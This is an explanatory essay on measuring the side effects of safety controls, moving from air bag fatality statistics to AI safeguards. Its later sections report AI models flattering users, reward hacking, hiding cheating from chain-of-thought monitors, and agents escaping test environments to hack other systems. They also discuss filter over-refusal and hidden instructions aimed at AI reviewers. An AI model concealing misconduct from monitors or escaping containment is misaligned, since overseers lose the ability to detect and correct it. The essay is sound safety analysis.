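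The children died because they were too close to the air bag when it inflated. An air bag must fill in less than a twentieth of a second, and it is most dangerous in the first two or three inches of its path. A baby in a rear-facing seat is always near the air bag. An older child without a belt slides towards the dashboard when the driver brakes, and the air bag then inflates against the child's head or neck. Of the 31 children, nine were babies in rear-facing seats and 18 were older children not wearing a belt.

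### Two ways to find the harm

NHTSA's crash investigators confirmed the first death caused by an air bag in 1991 and the first such death of a child in 1993, according to the agency's *Special Crash Investigations*. They examined medical records and the inside of the car to establish whether the air bag had caused the fatal injury. They counted a death only if the crash was otherwise survivable, which usually meant a change in speed of less than 25 mph. This rule made the count credible but probably too low, because an air bag can also kill someone in a faster crash.

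NHTSA also counted some deaths late. At the end of 1995, it knew of 30 deaths. Its final records, in *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009), list 40 up to that date, and nine of the ten it had missed were drivers. One likely reason is that the agency reviewed every recorded death of a child passenger but did not review drivers' deaths as thoroughly.

Investigations can show that air bags kill some children, but not whether they save more. Kahane's *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (1996) addressed that question by comparing cars with air bags for both front seats to cars with one only for the driver. He divided the number of front passengers killed by the number of drivers killed in the same crashes. A faster crash endangers both people, so differences in speed largely cancel out. If the passenger air bag made no difference, the ratio would be about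 the same in both kinds of car.

In cars with two air bags, 34 child passengers aged 10 or under and 24 of their drivers died, a ratio of 1.42. In cars with only a driver's air bag, 54 such children and 88 of their drivers died, a ratio of 0.61. The risk to children was therefore 131 per cent higher with the passenger air bag.

| Passengers included | Passenger deaths per driver death, two air bags | Passenger deaths per driver death, driver's air bag only | Difference in passengers' risk |
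|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5 and under | 1.92 | 0.86 | 124% higher |
| Age 10 and under | 1.42 | 0.61 | 131% higher |
| Age 15 and under | 0.79 | 0.81 | 3% lower |
| All ages | 1.05 | 1.19 | 12% lower |

Each row includes everyone in the rows above it. Adding the 11- to 15-year-olds hides the harm to younger children, and adding adults makes the passenger air bag look like a clear success.

These numbers were small, and the result depended on the comparison. For children aged 12 and under, the increase was 88 per cent compared with cars that had only a driver's air bag, but 28 per cent compared with a much larger group of cars that had no air bags. The smaller increase could have been due to chance. Kahane preferred this second estimate and wrote that the statistics alone would not ordinarily have settled the matter, but the investigations did because they had already shown how the children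 died. With eight more years of data, the estimated increase for children in frontal crashes was 47 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17 to 85.

Comparing death rates could not have revealed the harm air bags did to drivers. In cars with first-generation air bags, 29,361 drivers died in frontal crashes, and investigators eventually attributed 78 of those deaths to the air bags. Preventing all 78 would have reduced the total by about a quarter of 1 per cent, which is too small a change to detect. Among children, the share of deaths attributed to air bags was 42 per cent.

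### The 1998–1999 redesign

Early air bags were forceful partly because of the test they had to pass. The car hit a rigid barrier at 30 mph, and the air bag had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. Using an unbelted dummy made sense in the early 1980s, when fewer than 15 per cent of Americans wore seat belts, but 61 per cent wore them by 1996.

In March 1997, NHTSA allowed carmakers to use a gentler test, in which a sled slows down over an eighth of a second. Most carmakers responded by putting less gas, or less of the chemical that produces it, into their air bags. On average, peak pressure fell by 13 per cent, and pressure rose 24 per cent more slowly on the driver's side and 18 per cent more slowly on the passenger's. Some carmakers also changed the size or position of the air bag. By the start of the 1999 model year, nearly all new vehicles had met the new test, although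 a minority had needed no change.

Kahane compared older and newer air bag designs during the same years, when the advice to parents was the same. A comparison of deaths before and after 1998 would also have reflected parents moving their children to the back seat. In crash data from three states, the share of children aged 3 and under who rode in front fell from 26 per cent in 1995 to 8 per cent in 2001. The table shows deaths of children aged 12 and under that investigators attributed to air bags.

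| Years | Type of air bag | Children killed | Deaths per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1997 | Original | 65 | 887 |
| 1998–2003 | Original | 75 | About 350 |
| 1998–2003 | Certified under the gentler test | 15 | 62 |

The rate for the original design fell by 60 per cent between the two periods. Kahane attributes this to changes in behaviour, though some of it could have come from families using older cars less. In the same years, the rate with the newer air bags was another 83 per cent lower, almost twice the reduction NHTSA had predicted from tests with dummies.

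Children's risk of dying from any cause in a frontal crash was 45 per cent lower with the newer air bags than with the original ones. For children aged 1 to 5, the redesign removed the harm, but the air bag still gave no clear benefit, since their risk was about the same as with no passenger air bag. Children aged 11 and 12 benefited from both the original and the newer air bags.

The evidence that adults lost no protection is weaker. Kahane's best estimate was no change in drivers' risk, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 5 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise. For passengers aged 13 and over, it was a 5 per cent fall, with an interval from a 13 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise. He concludes that the redesign "entirely preserved" the benefits for people wearing belts. But 13,437 drivers died in frontal crashes in 1994. A 1 per cent rise would be 134 more deaths a year, slightly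 more than the 128 children a year whose deaths NHTSA had feared, so a loss too small for the study to detect could have cancelled the gain. Kahane's results also don't rule out the 0.3 to 2.8 per cent rise in deaths among correctly seated adults that NHTSA had predicted before the change.

The redesign was probably still worthwhile, because the best estimates for adults showed no loss and the benefit to children was large and certain. In a non-inferiority test of the kind described earlier, the new air bags would have passed for drivers if the acceptable loss had been set at 5 per cent, but failed if it had been set at 1 per cent.

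Some pickup trucks had a switch for turning off the passenger air bag, which avoided the trade-off if people used it correctly. A survey in 2000 found that drivers had left the air bag on for 26 per cent of passengers aged 1 to 6 and 70 per cent of those aged 11 and 12. They had turned it off for 56 per cent of passengers aged 70 or over, most of whom should have had it on. In 2003, carmakers began to phase in air bags that can use seat sensors to detect a child and then stay off or inflate gently. By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed no child deaths caused by air bags in vehicles from the 2004 model year or later.

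Deaths caused by air bags peaked at 52 in 1997 and fell to one in 2008, after which NHTSA stopped publishing regular counts. Its final count, to January 2009, was 296 deaths: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. The agency estimated that air bags had saved 28,244 people by then, or about 95 for each person killed. Nearly 90 per cent of the deaths were in vehicles built before 1998, many of which stayed on the road for years after engineers had corrected the design.

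### When people take more risks

A control can also cause harm by changing how people behave. Drivers who feel safer may drive faster, which also endangers pedestrians and cyclists. Researchers call this risk compensation. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* describes the strongest form of the theory, in which people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it.

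The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that people respond to safety measures by taking more risks in 1975. The United States had begun to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in the 1960s, and engineers expected them to prevent many deaths. Peltzman used trends from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them. The actual total was no lower than his prediction, and he concluded that drivers had offset the extra safety by taking more risks, some of which fell on pedestrians.

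His critics pointed out that his figures for people outside cars included motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing for reasons unrelated to car safety. His prediction also depended heavily on the form of his equations, and researchers who used other reasonable forms found that the rules had saved many lives. A more direct test compares cars that met the new standards with cars that didn't, in the same years. Those comparisons showed clear benefits for people in the cars and no matching rise in pedestrian deaths.

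The Munich taxi study gives stronger evidence that compensation can happen. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, tested for it with anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking during hard braking. The brakes had done well in tests but were still uncommon. The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them, so the two groups should not have differed much in skill or caution. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986.

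The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without them, and their drivers took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. But taxi drivers may compensate more than other people do, because they spend all day in their cars and gain from saving time.

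A control can have disappointing results even when people don't take more risks. In crash data from five US states, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32 per cent less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads, but about 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react. The British laboratory TRL found more accidents among older men and women driving cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they understood the system. It suggested that younger men might find it easier to press the pedal hard enough.

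Reviews generally conclude that people sometimes offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk, but rarely all of it, and that the evidence for large effects is weak. Assessors cannot subtract the same percentage from every control's benefit. Compensation seems more likely when people notice the control, when it changes what they can do, and when they gain something by taking more risk. Drivers feel anti-lock brakes working, for example, but do not see an air bag until a crash. However, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) notes that researchers knew little about which features of a control make people compensate, so it is better to measure the effect than to assume it.

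Kahane's ratios could not have shown whether drivers with air bags crashed more often. If they did, more drivers and more passengers would die, and the ratio between them would stay about the same. His 1996 estimate that air bags reduce drivers' deaths by 11 per cent holds only if the number of crashes doesn't change. Suppose 1,000 drivers and 200 pedestrians would die without air bags. With air bags and no change in driving, 890 drivers and still 200 pedestrians would die. If drivers then had 5 per cent more crashes of every kind, about 935 drivers and 210 pedestrians would die, and the number of lives saved would fall from 110 to about 55.

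### Calculating the net effect

An assessor can put these effects together with a short formula, applied to each group of people separately:

net benefit = harm prevented − harm caused by the control − harm shifted from elsewhere

An air bag prevents many driver deaths and causes a few. It doesn't protect pedestrians, so any extra risk they face from faster driving is shifted harm with no benefit to offset it. The assessor should publish the figure for each group as well as the total, because a large benefit to drivers doesn't compensate a child who is harmed.

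Nobody can count prevented harm directly. When a driver survives a crash, investigators usually can't tell whether he would have survived without the air bag. The assessor therefore needs a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the control. Harm that a control causes is often easier to count, because it can leave distinctive evidence, such as a fatal neck injury in a crash at 10 mph.

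Comparing death rates in cars with and without air bags gives the deaths prevented minus the deaths caused, because the deaths in cars with air bags include the people the air bags killed. The next table makes this comparison for the original passenger air bags, using figures from Kahane's 2006 evaluation. The expected number of child deaths is the number of drivers killed in cars with passenger air bags multiplied by the ratio of child to driver deaths in cars without them.

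| Age of child | Expected deaths without the air bag | Actual deaths with it | Difference | Deaths that investigators attributed to air bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 13 | 41 | 28 more | 27 |
| 1–5 | 71 | 164 | 93 more | 80 |
| 6–10 | 83 | 113 | 30 more | 37 |
| 11–12 | 62 | 30 | 32 fewer | 2 |

The last two columns come from different kinds of evidence and slightly different sets of crashes, yet they agree closely. Among children aged 10 and under, there were 151 more deaths than expected, and investigators traced 144 deaths to the air bags. This suggests that the original air bags saved very few children of that age. Among children aged 11 and 12, there were 32 fewer deaths than expected even though air bags had killed two, so the air bags must have saved about 34.

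Counting the harm a control causes doesn't work when that harm looks like the harm it was meant to prevent. If an 80-year-old dies of chest injuries in a fast crash, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the air bag caused them. In 1996, Kahane estimated that air bags reduced deaths among drivers aged 70 or over by only 1.5 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 12 per cent rise to a 15 per cent fall. The air bags might have had almost no effect on these drivers, or they might have killed about as many as they saved.

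### What exists for AI safeguards in 2026

A developer can use the same methods to find harm done by an AI safeguard. Software also makes that harm easier to limit, because the developer can withdraw a bad filter within hours, while old air bags stayed in cars for a decade or more.

AI companies already stage releases, often giving new models to a small group of users first, and Anthropic has run classifiers in shadow mode before letting them block anything. But companies mostly use these stages to limit misuse, and a small first stage can miss harm to a minority. Suppose a company tries a safeguard on 100,000 users, 1,000 of whom belong to a group in which it harms one person in 500. The company should expect two cases, but there is a 14 per cent chance that it will see none. By the rule of three, it would need about 1,500 users from that group to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least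 one case. The first stage should therefore include extra users from groups that the safeguard is likely to affect.

A company could easily create comparison groups by randomly assigning users to two versions of a filter, much as the Munich researchers assigned drivers to taxis. For the most dangerous subjects, both versions would have to block the same harmful requests and differ only in how they treat borderline ones. Companies may well run such trials privately, but there seem to be no published results on what happened to the users. Anthropic's public comparison of Fable with the less restricted Mythos covers only benchmarks. Comparing the two models' users would be misleading, because the organisations with access to Mythos have been vetted and probably differ from other users.

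The largest gap is the lack of incident reports that record harm done by a safeguard. AI companies have disclosed cases in which their models or agents misbehaved, but news of safeguards blocking legitimate work has come mostly from journalists and users. A useful report would state what the user was trying to do, what the safeguard did, what happened next and whether the harm would have happened anyway. Like NHTSA's rule about survivable crashes, the last item helps separate harm the safeguard caused from harm that would have occurred without it. If reports left it out, critics could blame a filter whenever a project failed after a refusal, and the company could always deny responsibility.

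Only partial results by user group are available, such as Anthropic's figures for biology requests and defensive security work. These figures measure how often filters intervene rather than how much harm the interventions cause. Companies often don't know a user's profession and may have good privacy reasons not to ask. They could still report results by language and type of task, and recruit volunteers from particular professions for closer study.

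NHTSA also had a database of every fatal crash on public roads, whichever company had made the car, so Kahane could compare millions of vehicles without relying on manufacturers to report harm. No AI regulator has an equivalent. When an AI safeguard contributes to harm, the company may have a record of the refusal, but the harm usually happens elsewhere. A hospital, laboratory or employer may know about the harm but not that an AI system was involved. Until someone connects those records, outsiders will have to rely mostly on what companies choose to publish and what users report.

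## Side effects of safeguards on AI systems

Even without incident reports, researchers can find some of the harm that AI safeguards cause by comparing saved copies of a model with and without a safeguard. The comparison has to measure something other than the score the safeguard was meant to improve.

### Flattery from training on human approval

Many developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a second AI system called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Bengio and colleagues consider RLHF an effective way to teach good behaviour, but warn that too much of it can make a model deceptive or sycophantic. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a wrong answer. Researchers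 have measured sycophancy in some detail.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

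The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people who enjoy flattery will give a flattering model good ratings. OpenAI described the update as "noticeably more sycophantic" but didn't publish a measurement of the change.

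*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how approval training can strengthen a tendency that a model already has. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer pushes for high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20 per cent of its answers, and each of those answers scores 1 point higher than a correction would. That share rises to 40 per cent with β = 1 and to 65 per cent with β = 2. A model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time would reach just 3 per cent with β = 1.

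Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They used questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This made the model agree with mistakes more often on the questions where agreement scored higher and less often on the others, so optimising for approval can also make a model more honest.

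Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistake. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects such ratings.

In small open models, however, most of the sycophancy seems to come from earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose developers published copies from each stage of training. The developers trained them first on large amounts of text, then on example conversations, and finally on preferences between answers. The table shows the models' sycophancy scores, in per cent, before and after the preference stage.

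| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

The score rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was a rise of only 0.3 points. One of the largest increases came after a later stage that rewards answers that can be checked automatically, when OLMo 3's score for agreeing with opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also found only a modest bias in three collections of human preferences. On average, people chose answers that were somewhat more validating, but often when agreement was appropriate.

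These results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because a reward based on live user ratings could have a stronger effect than the preference data used for these small models. But a developer who blamed all flattery on approval training would miss its other causes.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When a question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models trained only on text moved towards B. Those models mostly kept their answers when the user objected afterwards, but every model with later training gave up more of them. When the user only expressed doubt, the models with later training abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those in which they were most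 confident.

Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose a correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 point on the model's internal scale, and a user's claim reduces that lead by 2 points, so the model changes its answer. After more training, the lead is 5 points and the same claim reduces it by 3, so the model keeps its answer. It looks less sycophantic, although the claim has more influence than before. In their experiments, later training made these leads about 2 to 20 times as large. A larger lead also makes it harder for a user to correct the model when it is wrong.

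To test for flattery, a developer can ask each question neutrally, then with a wrong suggestion, and then with an objection after the model has answered. The test should include cases where the user is right, because otherwise a model that always disagreed with the user would pass. The developer should score the answers for accuracy instead of asking users whether they liked them, and run the test after every stage of training.

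A developer who finds that a model flatters users can penalize it during training whenever it agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making flattery worse. But the penalty only works if the developer can reliably detect such agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

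### Hidden misconduct from training against a monitor

The same problem can affect monitors that look for misconduct. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and another AI system can check this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can work far better than checking only the model's actions and answers.

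Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that penalising a model whenever a monitor flags something can lead the model to leave suspicious steps out of its reasoning while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI found this in its experiments in 2025, and its policy is not to grade a model's reasoning during training.

To see why it happens, suppose a model earns 1 point for a program that passes its tests and loses 2 points if the monitor finds evidence of cheating in the model's reasoning. The table shows the model's options on a task that is too hard to solve honestly.

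| What the model does | Points |
|---|---|
| Fails honestly | 0 |
| Cheats and writes about it | −1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including cheating that the monitor misses. Suppose the model cheats on 300 of 1,000 tasks before this training and the monitor catches 240 cases. Afterwards, it cheats on 400 and the monitor catches 6. Undetected cheating has risen from 60 cases to 394, but alarms have fallen by 97.5 per cent, which could be mistaken for success.

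In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pass the programming tests it could see while avoiding a monitor's objections. They then selected a version that often cheated and hid it, and the monitor caught only 1.4 per cent of the cheating. Because of that selection, the rate isn't typical, but it shows how badly a monitor can fail. They could still count the cheating because they had kept other tests out of the training.

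The researchers then tried to repair the model by rewarding reasoning that helped predict its answers, while limiting how much its answers could change. This was a large improvement, but the monitor still caught only 37.4 per cent of the remaining cheating, and it wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of the other answers. Without the limit, it caught 54.5 per cent but wrongly flagged 20.1 per cent. Rewarding longer reasoning barely helped.

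A model's reasoning can fail to reveal cheating even when the model wasn't trained against the monitor. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with deliberately faulty rewards and never penalised their reasoning. On one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model earned its reward by exceeding it. Some answers were three times as long as the limit, while the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Across three kinds of task, the monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the cheating on average. Yan and Hewitt then used an AI system to work out what each reward favoured and added that description to the prompt. The models wrote about it more openly, and scores for how well a monitor could detect the cheating rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

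Companies have also graded reasoning by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's account of one such mistake. During training, the AI graders that scored some of OpenAI's models could read the models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with this access scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts. OpenAI found no clear drop in how useful the reasoning was to monitors, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis.

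But the reviewer describes damage that OpenAI's tests could have missed. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader gave only those attempts lower scores. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, so an average score would hardly change. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed warnings like this at perhaps 3 per cent. A similar mistake at Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning to the reward system and affected three models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

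To detect concealment, testers need cases where other evidence shows whether the model misbehaved. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released many of OpenAI's test cases, along with code for a suitable score, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In its basic form, the score multiplies the share of misconduct that the monitor catches by the share of honest work it does not flag. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 2 per cent in the 1,000-task example, the score would fall from 0.78 to about 0.01.

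### What a model loses when developers remove dangerous knowledge

Developers can filter harmful documents out of the training data or use unlearning to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model. Either method can also remove useful knowledge, because biological weapons and vaccines rely on some of the same science.

Bengio and colleagues warn that unlearning can have unintended effects on other abilities, but they don't give a figure for the loss. A single average could easily hide such a loss. MMLU, a widely used exam for AI models, covers 57 subjects. If unlearning cut a model's virology score from 70 to 30 per cent and changed nothing else, its average across subjects would fall by only 0.7 points. The developer could truthfully report almost no loss of general ability, even though the model had become much less useful to virologists.

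A better test compares the model before and after unlearning on subjects that vary in how closely they relate to the dangerous one. After removing knowledge about dangerous viruses, for example, a developer could test vaccine design, general virology, immunology, plant biology and history. A large loss in plant biology would suggest that the method had removed far more than intended. The developer should also include practical tasks, because a model may still pass a multiple-choice exam but be unable to help interpret an experiment.

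The protection may not last either. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 report describes research in which people reversed unlearning by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because a determined attacker can retrain the model to undo the unlearning, while ordinary users who don't are left with the side effects. Developers should repeat the test after a small amount of further training. If the dangerous knowledge returns but the lost virology doesn't, unlearning has made the model worse for legitimate users without making it much safer.

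Filtering the training data seems to give open models stronger protection. According to Bengio and colleagues, it may work better against complex dangers, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. But training sets are so large that developers can't be sure they have found every harmful document, and a filter can also remove harmless ones. Suppose a collection has 10,000 dangerous documents and 10 million ordinary biology documents. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the ordinary ones would remove 9,500 dangerous documents and 100,000 ordinary ones.

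Filtering 100,000 documents out of the training data might do little harm if they were a random sample, because the remaining documents would cover the same subjects. It would do much more harm if they included most of the good material on virology. To find out, a developer can train two small models on the same data, one with the filter and one without, and compare their results in each subject. This costs more than testing unlearning, which needs only a finished model and a copy of it.

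### Who pays for a filter's mistakes

Over-refusal already affects biologists more than most users. A filter's burden can become even more unequal when rule-breakers learn to avoid it, because honest users have no reason to change their behaviour and keep setting off false alarms.

Scientific conferences and journals have introduced detectors, disclosure rules and limits on the use of AI to write and assess research papers. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on this use of AI and concluded that such safeguards can shift errors, extra work and risks to confidentiality onto other people. For example, an honest author may have to prove that she wrote her own paper, even though a dishonest one can rewrite the text until the detector accepts it.

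Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 break a rule against AI-written text. A detector catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest papers. Then three-quarters of the rule-breakers start using a tool that cuts their chance of detection to 10 per cent.

| | Rule-breakers caught | Honest authors accused | Honest share of those accused |
|---|---|---|---|
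| Before they adapt | 800 | 180 | 18% |
| After they adapt | 275 | 180 | 40% |

The detector hasn't changed, but an accusation is now much weaker evidence of guilt. The false accusations may also fall mostly on one group. If a quarter of the honest authors write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of them but only 1 per cent of the others, the average false-positive rate is still 2 per cent, but the second-language writers receive about 63 per cent of the false accusations.

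These numbers are invented. Wang and colleagues found good evidence that people manipulate AI reviewers and that conferences have introduced safeguards, but much less evidence on how people adapt once a new rule is in force. Many rule-breakers probably don't adapt, because they don't know how or don't bother.

A conference could measure false accusations by running its detector on papers published before AI writing tools became common and reporting the results separately by authors' language and field. Because writing styles change, it would also need recent papers whose authors had recorded how they wrote them. To measure adaptation, it could ask a separate team to try to evade the detector a few months after its introduction. The same approach works for a chatbot's filter if the developer collects harmless requests from each group of users and repeats the tests after offenders have had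 time to adapt.

### Private data and new software in monitoring systems

Monitoring users can help a company find people who misuse its AI system and close their accounts. But the company, or software acting for it, then reads private conversations, which may include medical problems, legal disputes or unpublished research. In their 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary users. In their 2026 report, they add that enforcement can hinder useful safety research. A researcher who tests a model for weaknesses may look like an attacker and lose her account.

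Conversation records kept for safety monitoring create a new risk because somebody could steal or misuse them. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day and keeps them all for 30 days stores about 300 million. Deleting them after two days reduces that to 20 million, but the service may then miss someone who spreads a dangerous project over several weeks. Keeping only suspicious conversations for longer would reduce the exposure, though false alarms would still cause the service to keep some harmless users' private messages longer.

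A company can test this protection by placing invented records in the store and checking whether they turn up where they shouldn't. It can also ask security testers to try to reach the store with an ordinary employee's access. Neither test measures how many users stop asking sensitive questions because they know someone might read them. The company could estimate that by surveying users or comparing what people ask under different privacy settings, although people who choose more privacy probably ask different questions anyway.

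Monitoring software can also fail or become a target. An AI monitor has to read material from the people it is checking, so they can try to influence it. Wang and colleagues cite public manuscripts whose authors had hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers. A human reviewer might never notice the hidden text, so using an AI reviewer adds a weakness. A tester can check for this weakness by adding harmless misleading text to work of known quality and seeing whether the verdict changes.

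### Dangers of safety testing

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, but the tests can themselves cause harm. Lu (2026) explains in *Safe AI Evaluation* that testers sometimes switch off selected safeguards to see what a model would do without them. They may do this just after training has given the model new abilities, when nobody yet knows how capable it is.

An AI agent can also do much more during a test than ordinary software can. When ordinary software fails a test, it normally does nothing more until a programmer changes it. An agent that fails can make a new plan, write itself a tool, ask another agent for help or look for another way to reach the goal. Testers usually give it a goal without specifying the method. If it can't solve the task inside the test environment, it may try to use something outside.

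OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report of December 2026. Lu notes that the OpenAI incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that a United Nations scientific panel has examined how the agents' behaviour combined with weaknesses in the systems around them. Lu lists several problems across the recent incidents: wrongly configured network boundaries, weak authentication, unclear permissions, inadequate monitoring and failures to stop a test. The disclosures show that the hazard is real, but we can't estimate how often it occurs without knowing how many similar tests ended safely.

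Lu's main remedy is to put the test environment inside a second boundary that stays in force when testers relax the controls inside it. Suppose an agent gets out of the inner environment in 1 of every 100 runs, and the outer boundary fails in 1 of every 1,000. If the failures are independent, an agent reaches the outside world in 1 of every 100,000 runs, so a company that makes 20,000 runs has an 18 per cent chance of at least one escape. But if both boundaries depend on one network setting, and someone gets it wrong in 1 of every 1,000 runs, the company could have about 20 escapes.

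Lu describes five designs in all. The last column of the table suggests a way to check each one before a risky test.

| Design | What it is for | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Nested containment | Protecting real systems if an agent leaves the inner environment | Open the inner boundary and attempt a harmless outside connection |
| Diverse supervisors | Having people or AI systems with different expertise assess risky actions | Propose an action whose danger only one specialist is likely to notice |
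| Independent verifier | Using separate evidence to confirm that a control worked | Disable the control and see whether the verifier reports it |
| Silent monitoring | Recording what the agent does without showing it the findings | Search everything the agent can read for those findings |
| Coordinated shutdown | Stopping work that the agent has delegated or scheduled | Have a harmless program schedule a task, then shut the program down |

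Silent monitoring also helps prevent concealment, because an agent that can read the monitor's findings may learn what the testers are looking for and change its behaviour during the test. Shutdown has to be coordinated because stopping an agent can start something else. For example, another program may be set to begin a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so the testers have to disable that task first.

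Lu reports no trials of these designs, so no reduction in risk has been measured yet. Using several supervisors takes time and money, and an environment with no outside connections may be too unrealistic to show how an agent would behave in use. Lu suggests putting simulated outside systems between the two boundaries, so that testers can watch what an agent does after it leaves the inner environment. If the agent threatens the outer boundary or exceeds the limits of the test, or if testers can no longer monitor it properly, they should stop the run, even if they lose the result.

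## Deciding whether a control is good enough

The three tests might show that a filter hinders some users, stops most misuse and occasionally harms someone. Whoever decides whether to use it can't simply add up these results, because they come in different units and affect different people. Medical device makers and British safety inspectors have established ways of making such decisions, and AI companies have begun to borrow from safety engineering.

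### Weighing residual risk against benefits

Once every control is in place, Clause 8 of ISO 14971 requires medical device makers to evaluate all the remaining risks together and weigh them against the benefits of using the device. A control that impairs the device reduces those benefits, and any danger it fails to stop or harm it causes adds to the remaining risk.

BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains that several small risks can add up to a large one, so the total risk matters even if each risk is acceptable separately. A manufacturer could reasonably accept one hazard that seriously injures 1 patient in 10,000 but reject a device with 50 such hazards, which would seriously injure about 1 patient in 200.

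If the total risk is too high, the manufacturer can add controls, change the device or restrict its use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. Keeping children out of the front seat was a similar restriction for air bags. If nothing lowers the risk enough, the manufacturer has to abandon the device. Even if the risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must tell users about any significant risks that remain.

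The manufacturer judges the total using the method and criteria in its risk management plan. However, the standard allows manufacturers to complete parts of the plan later, so a manufacturer may have set a limit after seeing the results. The standard also doesn't specify how large the benefits must be.

Weighing benefits against risks is harder for AI than for medical devices. A patient who accepts a device's risks usually also gets its benefits, but a chatbot's users get most of its benefits while strangers bear much of the risk of misuse. A large total benefit doesn't show that those strangers would accept the risk.

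### When a company may refuse a safety measure

British law puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave out a safety measure. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case, Edwards v. National Coal Board, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

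A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it saves. Suppose a guard costs £1 million a year, including lost production, and prevents one death every five years. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000 a year. The cost is 2.5 times that, so the guard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

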